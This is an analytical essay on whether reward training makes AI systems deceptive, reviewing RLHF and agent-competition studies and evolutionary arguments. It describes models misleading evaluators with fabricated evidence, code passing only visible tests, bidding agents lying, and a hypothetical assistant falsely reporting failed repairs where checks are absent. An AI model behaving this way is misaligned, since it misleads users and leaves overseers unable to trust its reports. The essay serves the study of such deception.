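This is the strongest evidence here for more than a rule about visible behaviour. But it concerns what another bird can see, not what it believes, and Bugnyar and colleagues acknowledge that most researchers find little evidence that animals attribute false beliefs to others. A raven could guard its food because it understands what other birds can see, without being able to plan a deception.

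### Defining intention by behaviour

Computer scientists have tried to define intention in a way that applies to machines. With a behavioural definition, researchers don't have to interpret a machine's internal workings or trust the reasons a language model gives for misleading someone.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that the full definition can count agents as intending outcomes they don't believe they can influence.

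Their own first version is that an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

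The same reasoning applies to a robot that turns off its light at the food. Suppose it scores 100 with the light off but only 80 with it on, because the light attracts competitors. If leaving the light on were guaranteed to keep competitors away, it would also score 100 and be just as good. If the score counts as what the robot wants, the robot intends to keep competitors away.

That conclusion seems wrong, and Ward and colleagues can reject it because, in the main form of their definition, intention depends on the agent's beliefs about what its actions cause, and the robot has no beliefs about competitors. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) also requires that other actions were available. This rules out intent in the hoverfly, which can't remove its stripes, but it is less clear how the requirement applies to a robot whose inputs and weights fix its response.

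A behavioural test is more useful. Researchers could put the evolved robot among competitors that can't see its light. It would still turn off its light at the food, because its weights can't change. If they evolved a new population among such competitors, selection would no longer favour turning off the light there. The behaviour adapts to its effect on others across generations, but not within any individual robot. An individual drongo does adjust its calls to their effect.

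*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses behavioural definitions of belief and deception from earlier work by Ward and others. An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. A sender deceives a receiver if it intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver has a false belief, and the sender doesn't share that belief.

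One example is a game in which the sender is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise. The sender can defend or retreat. The receiver sees only this choice and wants to attack only a weak sender. The sender gets 2 points if the receiver doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The receiver attacks only senders that retreat. A weak sender therefore gets 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating, so it should defend.

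If the receiver were certain not to attack, a weak sender would prefer to retreat, for a payoff of 3. It therefore defends to prevent an attack. The receiver acts as though the sender were strong, when it is weak. Because the sender would defend whether it was strong or weak, it doesn't count as believing that it is strong, so the definition classes this as deception. But by the same test, it doesn't count as believing that it is weak either.

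Sahbane and colleagues trained a sender by simple trial and error, and without safeguards it learned to defend every time. Their program, which checks every possible situation in the game, classed this as deceptive. The definition therefore includes deception learned through reward by a sender with no idea what the receiver believes. To detect planning, researchers could tell the weak sender for the first time that the receiver already knows its type and will attack. A planner would retreat at once, because retreating would earn it 1 instead of nothing, whereas a sender that had only learned to defend would keep defending until further training changed its behaviour.

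## Do AI systems rewarded for success come to mislead others?

Sahbane and colleagues' sender could only defend or retreat, but a language model, an AI system that produces text, has far more ways to mislead. Developers often train these models by rewarding a result, such as approval or a sale, without specifying how to reach it. If false claims win approval as often as true ones, this training makes the model more likely to produce both.

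To show that the reward causes misleading behaviour, researchers need to measure truth separately from success and compare the trained system with one that didn't get the same reward. Early examples lacked such a comparison. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short stretches of behaviour they preferred. OpenAI's announcement of the work described a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to move between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators saw only the camera's view, so a fake grasp could earn as much reward as a real one. This is a single anecdote, so it doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs.

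### More convincing but no more correct

The same approach, applied to language models, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the language model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and one on people's general preferences between chatbots' replies. In the other task, the model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests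 of each one. This imitated human evaluators, who tended to write a few simple tests of their own.

The receivers were 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. The researchers paid them more for correct judgements and didn't tell them whether an output came from the model before or after training.

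Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with the first reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with the second. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30 to 48 per cent. With the first reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5 per cent of the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing.

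Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing and in one case included statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one example, its program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58 per cent for the untrained model's program.

Wen and colleagues also linked these changes to the reward. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

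But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious flaw in the study's code for the story task, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The program cut the stories to a small fraction of their length before giving them to the model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the trained model could rarely work out the right answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it couldn't tell whether an answer was right and could reward only how persuasive the argument was.

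Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model. They gave both models the full story and made some smaller changes. Training for predicted approval now raised the language model's accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50 per cent in the original study. The reward rose as well.

The critics attribute the original result entirely to the missing information, but their own control experiment doesn't quite support this. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They conclude that the model was no longer exploiting the reward. But a model that earns more reward while still guessing may be learning to persuade, which was Wen and colleagues' concern. Only a new test with human evaluators could settle this, and they didn't run one.

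Wen and colleagues defend the restricted information as realistic, because people often judge answers without time to check a long source. This defense is reasonable, but they don't mention these restrictions in their paper and present the setup as ordinary training. The experiment is better evidence about what happens when neither the model nor its judge can find the truth than about ordinary training. The programming result is less affected. However, the program also cut about a third of the problems short, and a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged the dense code that confused evaluators.

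Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. They say this has already happened in deployed products that developers optimised for users' feedback. They distinguish this feedback from the ratings of hired annotators.

### What raters prefer

Even raters who could check an answer may prefer a pleasing one. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data from the AI company Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training models to satisfy a reward model based on such preferences sometimes made them less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in preference data carries over to the trained model's behaviour.

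*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. Training rewarded the model for satisfying an evaluator, and the share of responses with the top rating rose sharply, to more than 80 per cent. In a marketplace scenario, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. This is further evidence that satisfaction and misleading language can increase together, but only some of these categories necessarily mislead, since an empty phrase may just waste the reader's time.

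Training on preferences doesn't always have this effect. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines faked answers, which seem to comply with a harmful request but are deliberately useless. Models trained to imitate example answers faked slightly more often than models trained on preferences between answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison used only six publicly available models, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Faking an answer to a harmful request also differs from flattering a rater, and training could affect one without affecting the other.

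### Winning customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for winning a direct competition. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character chose a product to buy, a candidate to vote for or a post to like. The program discarded the less popular message and trained the model to produce the other, along with the reasoning that had led to it. A second training method also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. Neither method rewarded truth or penalised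 falsehood.

To measure the change, El and Zou ran the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items for each task. GPT-4o checked the sales pitches for unfair or deceptive practices, and the speeches and posts for numbers that weren't in the source. The table gives the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged. The figures in brackets show the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, in percentage points above 50 per cent.

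| Task and model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+0.1) | 1.27 (+0.5) |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+6.3) | 2.60 (+5.9) |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+2.4) | 7.23 (+3.0) |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+4.2) | 6.41 (+4.9) |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+5.4) | 4.79 (+7.5) |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (+2.8) | 5.53 (+2.4) |

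Flagged messages became more common in every row except the last. In one example, an untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material, while a trained model's pitch called it silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. El and Zou also found more populist language in the speeches and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts, but neither necessarily misleads anyone.

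The large relative increases reflect small absolute changes. Deceptive sales pitches by Qwen rose by 57 per cent, from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15. Its posts with invented numbers rose by 189 per cent, from about 17 to 49. El and Zou's abstract also combines results that don't belong together. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales under one training method with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing under another. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

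It is also unclear whether the false claims helped the messages win. When Llama learned from comments as well, the share of its sales pitches that were flagged rose by 0.32 percentage points, and its share of wins rose by 5.93 points. Even if every additional flagged pitch had turned a certain defeat into a certain win, these pitches would explain only about a twentieth of the improvement. For Qwen's posts, the same calculation gives at most about two fifths. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive but sold almost no better, and Llama's posts became more popular even though they contained fewer invented numbers.

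El and Zou report strong correlations between success and harmful behaviour in eight of ten cases. However, each correlation can involve at most three points, one for the untrained model and one for each of its two trained versions. The false claims may partly be a by-product of a more specific or enthusiastic style that audiences like. If so, they wouldn't count as functional deception, since they wouldn't persist because they mislead the audience.

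In a test with people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the original Llama model and one from the version that had also learned from comments. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent. But if 2.6 per cent of its pitches were deceptive, only one or two of the 49 would be. The test shows that training made the pitches more appealing, but it can't show that deception was the reason.

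The measurements have weaknesses too. A false claim in a post may contain no numbers, and a number missing from the source may still be true. Human labels agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but only ten of those pitches were honest, too few to show whether GPT-4o wrongly flags one honest pitch in a hundred. Even that error rate would matter, because it flags only one to three in a hundred overall. El and Zou repeated the checks three times but don't report repeating the training, so it's hard to tell how much of the change was due to chance.

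The researchers repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, whose members had only an age, sex, level of education, income and urban or rural home. The trained models again won more often. Deceptive sales pitches rose by 18 per cent on average, but invented numbers in campaign speeches didn't increase on average. In social media posts, they rose by 77 per cent in one of the four combinations of model and training method, and fell in the other three. Training can therefore make models more successful without making them more misleading, though the result seems to depend on the audience.

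A useful control would be a model trained on messages chosen at random. If that model also made more false claims, the extra training would be responsible rather than the audience's choices. Using receivers who can discover a false claim and refuse to buy again would also help. El and Zou point out that real users may know enough to penalise invented information.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

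Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) claim in *Evolving Deception* that deception emerges spontaneously when AI agents compete and revise their strategies. Their agents were language models that could rewrite the instructions they followed. The models' weights, the numbers that training normally adjusts, stayed the same.

The agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for no more than $5,000. One developer would charge as little as $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Each bidder knows its own limits, but the client sees only what the bidders claim. An honest bid from either developer would fail to meet one of the client's requirements.

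GPT-4o played the client and was instructed to consider whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements. It also played the auditor, which compared each bidder's claims with its true limits. Using one model for both roles is a weakness, although two human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with the client's choice 96 per cent of the time and largely agreed with the auditor about which statements were deceptive. The experts chose the winner using the same unverified claims as the client, so their agreement doesn't show that the client could detect false ones.

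The reward was winning the contract. After a bidding session, an agent learned whether it had won, reflected on its strategy and rewrote its instructions once. The study compared the same agent before and after this revision. The table shows the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Sessions with a falsehood | False claims per session | Sessions won |
|---|---|---|---|
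| Qwen3-Max | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 | 8% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 | 4% → 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 | 2% → 32% |
| GPT-5 | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 | 6% → 48% |
| Grok-4 | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 | 10% → 40% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 | 4% → 36% |

Falsehoods increased in all six models, but they were already present in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before any agent had revised anything. Competition over repeated sessions can't have caused these initial falsehoods. They could have come from the models' earlier training, from the instruction to persuade the client, or from scenarios in which the truth was unattractive.

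On average, false claims per session rose by about a tenth, while the share of sessions won rose more than sixfold. Some of the agents' success may have come from more effective lies, as Ying and colleagues argue. But the agents could also have learned to address the client's requirements more clearly, and the study doesn't separate these two explanations.

The win rates are hard to interpret. The client had to choose one of two bidders, so the bidders' win rates should add up to 100 per cent. They do in a separate set of multi-turn debates, but in the single-turn sessions that provide the "before" figures, they never add up to more than 16 per cent. Either most of these sessions had no recorded winner or the researchers calculated the rates differently, so part of the apparent improvement may not be real.

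A second inconsistency affects the measure of deception that rose most. Ying and colleagues report that the proportion of conversational turns containing a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent for GPT-5. When each session has only one turn, this should equal the proportion of sessions containing a falsehood, but that was 94 per cent before the revision. The published formulas can't produce both 64 and 94 per cent from the same single-turn sessions.

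The debates provide another way to check whether lying helped. When the models had no permission to deceive, the winning side made more false claims per session in five of the seven pairings and fewer in the other two. Seven pairings are too few to show a reliable connection between false claims and winning, and the models also differed in other abilities.

### Did honest bidders lose?

Ying and colleagues also tried to steer the revisions. In 10 scenarios with three models, they advised some agents to use deception, advised others to win without lying, and gave the rest neither kind of advice. All the agents were also told they could misrepresent themselves, which contradicted the advice to be honest.

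The experiment doesn't show how a truthful bidder would have done, because the agents advised to be honest still made false claims. Gemini won every contract after this advice, but by the auditor's count, it and Kimi then made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without the advice. Ying and colleagues call the increase greater rhetorical intensity, although they define the measure as the number of distinct deceptive claims. The advised agents also made their false claims in fewer turns.

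This also weakens the claim that deceptive strategies work in more situations than honest ones. Agents applied a strategy developed in one scenario to nine others. Gemini and Qwen won in all nine after being advised to deceive, while Qwen won 67 per cent of the time after being advised to be honest. But the strategy Qwen used after the advice to be honest may not have been honest. The client also couldn't check promises in any of the nine scenarios, so promising whatever the client wanted should have worked in each.

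Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Their experiment doesn't test this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and there was no population in which some strategies could spread at the expense of others. A proper test would introduce a few truthful bidders into a population of deceptive ones and follow them over many rounds. It should also include agents that receive random reports of winning and losing. If these agents became just as deceptive, being asked to write a better strategy would be enough to explain the change.

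The agents' own reflections make the study weak evidence for deception without intent. Among agents that revised their strategies without advice, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80 per cent of turns and Qwen in 60 per cent. When these agents assessed their own statements, they identified all those the auditor had classed as deceptive. Kimi described its misleading claims as "bluffing", a normal practice in bargaining.

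Such statements show that the agents, unlike the Lausanne robots, had some representation of deception. They don't prove that the agents planned their deception, since a model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its choice. They also come only from agents with permission to deceive, so they don't show whether the agents without permission misled the client deliberately.

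## How far does the argument from evolution carry over to AI training?

Ying and colleagues' bidders could describe their own bluffs, so they can't show whether an AI system might come to deceive with no idea of deception at all. The argument from evolution holds that it might:

1. Training makes a system more likely to do whatever raises its reward.
2. The reward sometimes depends on what a receiver believes.
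3. In some of these cases, an accurate signal earns less than a misleading one.
4. Training can therefore produce functional deception, even if the system has no deceptive aim and its developers want it to be honest.

Hendrycks (2023) makes a broader version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or even reproduction. They also fit the training of a single model, because its replies vary, its adjusted weights carry over to the next step, and rewarded replies become more common.

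Hendrycks's examples of traits that could spread in AI systems include being useful to the user and only appearing useful. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, by which he means that they will tend to spread at the expense of humans, whatever they intend. The conclusion of the numbered argument is much weaker.

### An assistant that has to admit failure

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to fix a program, and the assistant fails. It can admit this or claim that the program now works. It receives a reward of 1 if the user approves of its reply.

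In this invented example, users approve of 30 per cent of honest failure reports. They approve of 90 per cent of false success reports if they don't notice the failure, and of none if they do. If the chance of noticing is q, the approval rate for false reports is 0.9(1 − q), which is above the honest reports' 0.3 whenever q is below two thirds. If one user in four notices, users approve of 67.5 per cent of false reports, over twice the rate for honest ones.

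Training can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes gives, so the assistant must sometimes claim success after a failure before training can reward that claim. Training can also strengthen traits that merely accompany rewarded replies, such as a cheerful tone. To test whether false reports spread because they mislead users, researchers could train a second copy of the assistant with users who already know whether the repair worked. If false reports spread only in the first copy, they spread because they misled people, which makes them functional deception.

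Here the reward depends on what users believe, because they rate the repair they think they got. If an automatic test of the program decided the reward instead, the report wouldn't affect it, so training would encourage neither false reports nor honest ones. The repaired program might also pass the test without working properly elsewhere, much as Ofria's digital organisms passed his test.

Whether honesty earns less depends partly on when users rate the repair. If they waited a week, perhaps nine in ten would have noticed a failure, and a false report would earn only 0.09. Developers could also raise the reward for admitting failure to 0.7, which would beat the 0.675 that a false report earns when a quarter of users notice. That reward has to stay below the reward for a real repair, though, or training will favour giving up.

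The premises hold in some training schemes but not in others, and the conclusion is only that training can produce deceptive signals, which leaves open how often it does. An assistant could produce them without knowing that it had failed. Hendrycks discusses Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves because this helps them deceive others. An assistant that overestimated how well its repairs worked would sincerely claim success and earn the same approval. If developers could compare its statements with its internal beliefs, they would find that the two matched.

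### Is a model in training an adversary?

One objection is that this argument wrongly treats the model as an opponent. A defence that stops 99 per cent of hacking attempts soon stops almost none, because hackers look for weaknesses and switch to whatever still works. A model in training isn't looking for weaknesses unless it is already misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers don't want. Assuming that it is misaligned would make the argument for expecting deception circular. On this view, a training method that produced good behaviour 99 per cent of the time would be close to a solution.

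The Lausanne robots weren't adversaries in this sense either. They were in conflict because Floreano and colleagues had chosen a scoring system under which a robot could lose points by helping others find the food. Selection produced signals that worked against the receivers, even though no robot wanted anything and the researchers hadn't asked for misleading lights.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, warns against the same confusion in a different setting. She mainly discusses how AI developers signal that their work benefits society, for example by publishing ethical principles. A signal can differ from what its sender intended, and some senders have no intentions at all. If people assume that every signal is intentional, calling one misleading amounts to accusing the sender of bad faith.

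The objection also overstates how far the hacker comparison fails. Suppose that developers check 99 per cent of the assistant's success reports, and that a false report earns nothing if it is checked. If the assistant can't tell which reports they will check, a false one earns on average 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, far less than honesty earns. But suppose the unchecked reports all concern programs that run on a customer's own equipment. The assistant can then learn to report falsely in just those cases, where a false report earns the full 0.9. Training can produce this behaviour even though nobody, including the model, is looking for a gap in the checks.

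The objection is right that a hacker who finds a gap may try to widen it or look for others, while training only strengthens replies that the model has tried, in situations that came up during training.

### Would false reports lead to scheming?

An assistant could misreport its failed repairs and do nothing worse. A scheming AI would go much further, planning to gain power while pretending to share its developers' aims. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) see very little reason to expect scheming.

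They are answering an argument by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. He argues that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, because good behaviour would help it reach that goal later. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to behave as well. So there are "more" possible schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

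Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. Nearly all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers elsewhere, yet networks trained on the examples get new sums right. Other researchers deliberately made networks that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at a network that was right on 98.5 per cent of new examples.

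Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a goal stored separately from its behaviour. In their view, it learns many habits that particular situations set off, and people may find it convenient to describe the result as a goal. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at little black dots that are usually flies. They think there is no precise answer, and that this doesn't matter as long as the frog behaves suitably in the situations it is likely to meet.

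This is a good reply to the counting argument, but the assistant's false reports don't depend on counting. A frog catches the same food whether it snaps at flies or at black dots, so selection favours neither. After a failed repair, however, an honest reply differs from one that pleases the user, and the reward favours the pleasing, false one. A network that generalises well may then misreport other failures that users can't see. Belrose and Pope say that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way people want, but that bias can only help if the rewards match what people want.

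How far the habit would spread is much less clear. If a monitoring program asked the assistant whether its repair had worked, the assistant could easily make the same false claim, because the question is nearly the same. The developers would then get false information even though the assistant wasn't resisting them. Switching off the monitor would be a different behaviour, which training on repairs had never rewarded. Hendrycks suggests that a system with slight selfish tendencies could find more uses for them as it gained power, and that each success would reinforce them. He calls such scenarios speculative.

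Functional deception can make oversight less reliable without turning into opposition to oversight. To show that it does turn into opposition, researchers would need evidence from new settings. For example, they could check whether assistants trained to please users on repairs also interfere with logs or tests they have never encountered.

### What the experimenters built in

Even if the robots evolved misleading lights many times in one arena, that can't show what would happen in a different one. This arena had several features that made misleading worthwhile, and each has at least a loose counterpart in the assistant's training.

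| Built into the experiment | What it did | Counterpart for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Room for only eight of ten robots at the food | A robot that informed others could lose points | An honest failure report loses approval |
| A blue light that any robot could use without penalty | Misleading others was free | A false report takes no more effort than a true one |
| Food and poison that looked alike from a distance | Receivers could gain from watching others' lights | Users can't check every repair |
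| Unrelated robots in each colony | Helping a rival didn't help copies of the sender's genome | The user's benefit counts only if it affects the rating |
| Copying the 200 robots with the highest scores | Only a robot's own points mattered | Each reply earns its own rating |

The 2007 experiment varied relatedness and the selection rule, but it didn't vary the amount of room at the food or penalize robots for using their lights, so it doesn't show how much either factor mattered. The robots also couldn't develop a new way to signal, because they had only one light and could vary only when they used it.

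The robot results show that individual scoring and a conflict of interest can be enough to make signals less helpful to receivers, even in a system far too simple to plan anything. They don't show how often AI training meets those conditions. The assistant's false report is also a much clearer case of falsification than anything the robots did, since they may only have suppressed information.

### Does evolution count as evidence?

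Some critics would leave evolution out of the discussion altogether. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to forecasts of AI progress based on human evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted leap in AI abilities, too sudden for existing safety methods to keep up with. People who expect it often point out that human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards.

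Pope thinks this happened for a reason specific to evolution. Genes set up a brain that learns throughout life, but for most of history nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. Assuming two updates a second over 20 years, he estimates that a brain takes about 1.2 billion learning steps for each step of evolution. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, culture could advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't train a model for billions of steps, delete it, and make one small change to the design of the next.

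Pope makes a similar point about values. People today want things that don't help them leave more offspring, and some writers see this as a warning that AI systems will depart from what their training rewarded. Pope objects that a modern person isn't an ancient human in new surroundings. Each person's brain learns afresh from different experiences, so he regards ancient and modern humans as separate training runs.

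Neither point applies to the Lausanne robots, because they did not learn during their lives. Selection acted directly on their networks' weights, as AI training does, rather than on instructions for building a learner. In this respect, the robots are a better model of AI training than human evolution is.

Pope goes further and says that nobody should cite an evolutionary event in forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration, if it had a known cause that doesn't operate in AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would also throw out most other arguments from comparable cases. The disagreement matters less for functional deception, because its cause is a reward for misleading someone, and researchers can look for that directly in a training scheme. Hoverflies and robots help to explain what is happening only if researchers find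 such a reward.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay from November 2025, criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for trusting a theoretical connection between evolution and AI training over direct evidence. It points out that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. That is a reasonable challenge to a theory that predicts such plots. It tells us less about false reports of success, because users don't catch the ones that deceive them. Finding those requires comparing what a system reports with what it did.

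### How gradient training differs from selection

The program that evolved the robots had no information about which weights had helped a robot. Gradient training, the usual method for neural networks, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would make rewarded outputs more or less likely, then adjusts all the weights together.

Pope regards this as an important advantage. He argues, in a reply to *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, that a method that uses a system's internal structure in this way controls the system better than one that uses only its results, even if the people using the method don't know how the system works inside. That seems right, but the better control is over how well the system scores. If approval is a poor guide to honesty, a more efficient method may just lead the system to make false reports sooner.

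A little mathematics shows another difference. Let F be the average reward for a false report and H the reward for an honest one. In a standard model of selection called replicator dynamics, which Rosenstock also uses, each generation copies strategies according to how well they did. If x is the share of the population that gives false reports, it changes at the rate

x(1 − x)(F − H).

Now let x be the probability that a single model gives a false report, and suppose that it depends on one adjustable number, θ, through x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average reward is xF + (1 − x)H, and its slope with respect to θ is x(1 − x)(F − H). If training moves θ in proportion to this slope, x changes at a rate proportional to

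x²(1 − x)²(F − H).

Both processes move towards whichever report earns more. But the extra factor of x(1 − x) makes gradient training much slower when a behaviour is rare, because the model learns about a reply only by giving it. If x starts at 20 per cent instead of 1 per cent, change is initially about 16 times as fast under selection and about 260 times as fast under gradient training. The starting point clearly matters, though these figures are only a rough guide because real models have billions of weights and more elaborate training methods.

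The robots began with random weights, and their lights meant nothing until receivers had evolved a response. A language model, by contrast, first learns to predict enormous amounts of mostly human text. Before training on approval starts, it can already write "the program now works", and users already understand and often believe such sentences. In effect, the signal and the response, which evolved together slowly in the robots, are already in place. This strengthens the inference to AI, because a misleading reply is available from the start of that training.

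Pretraining also helps honesty. Human text contains plenty of honest admissions of failure and explanations of why honesty matters, so developers can strengthen what a model has already learned instead of starting from random noise. The benefit may spread to other tasks because the same weights serve many purposes, though false reporting can spread for the same reason. We can't tell from the robots which tendency wins, because they had only one task and no ideas about honesty to draw on.

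The robots competed with each other for places near the food, which gave them a particular reason to hide information. That reason is absent in ordinary training on approval, where an assistant that admits failure loses nothing to another assistant. But a sender can mislead a receiver without competing with it, as a hoverfly misleads a bird without being after its food. The argument depends on the sender doing better when the receiver is wrong, and approval scores can create that condition without any rivals.

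The lack of a changing population also removes frequency dependence, which limits deception in animals. Birds grow wary as they meet more mimics, but if a reward model stays fixed during training and gives a high score to the first false report of success, it will give the same score to the thousandth. This strengthens the case for expecting deception, at least until developers update the reward model or users stop believing the assistant.

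### When the receiver can change the rules

People can redesign AI training, and this weakens the inference more than any other difference. A bird can refuse to eat striped insects, but it can't decide which flies will reproduce. Developers can reward honest failure reports, check more repairs, change the training data, and train the model again. Deception that would have spread unopposed in nature may therefore last only until someone notices it.

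Developers can correct misreporting only if someone notices it. An assistant might misreport 100 of every 1,000 failures, 90 in ways that developers can detect and 10 in ways they can't. Retraining that removed all 90 would cut false reports by nine tenths, but the developers' tests would then find none, even though 10 remained.

Hendrycks thinks this is why no training objective can eliminate all deception. He compares it with human societies, which have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of them. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he argues that people with predatory tendencies often restrain themselves when they might get caught, and so pass those tendencies on. His other example is Volkswagen, which fitted its cars with software that changed how the engine ran during emissions tests. Because people at Volkswagen cheated deliberately,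 the case shows how a test can fail but not that the same thing happens without intent, which the digital organisms illustrate better.

Developers can also do things that societies cannot, such as examine a model's internal workings and run the same model through thousands of situations. Hendrycks recommends such inspection alongside better objectives, though he doubts that honesty checks alone will be enough.

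### Selection among products

Hendrycks is mainly concerned about competition between companies, which does involve a population of AI systems. Companies release different systems, customers choose among them, and developers copy whatever succeeds. He expects systems with weak constraints to do better because they have more options. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has every option open to an agent told never to break it, and sometimes illegal ones as well.

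To show that natural selection can operate outside biology, he points to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes. In its usual form, it is

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)] / w̄.

Here z is the trait, such as the share of its own failures that an assistant misreports, and z̄ is the average of z. Similarly, w is how widely each design spreads, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term on the right is positive if designs with more of the trait spread more widely. The second term covers changes between one version of a design and the next, including developers' deliberate improvements.

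Suppose two equally common assistants misreport 20 and 40 per cent of their failures, an average of 30 per cent. If the less honest one attracts 12 new customers for every 10 that the other attracts, the average among those customers is 30.9 per cent. If both companies also cut their assistants' rates by 5 percentage points in the new versions, the average falls to 25.9 per cent. Selection favours the less honest product, but its effect is much smaller than that of the developers' corrections.

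The equation holds whichever term is larger, so it can't show that selection will dominate AI development, as Hendrycks fears it may. For that to happen, selection would have to increase dishonesty by more than developers' corrections reduce it. If the less honest assistant attracted three times as many customers, selection alone would raise the average to 35 per cent, and the same 5-point correction would only bring it back to 30. That assistant's developer would also be reducing the dishonesty that might be attracting the customers.
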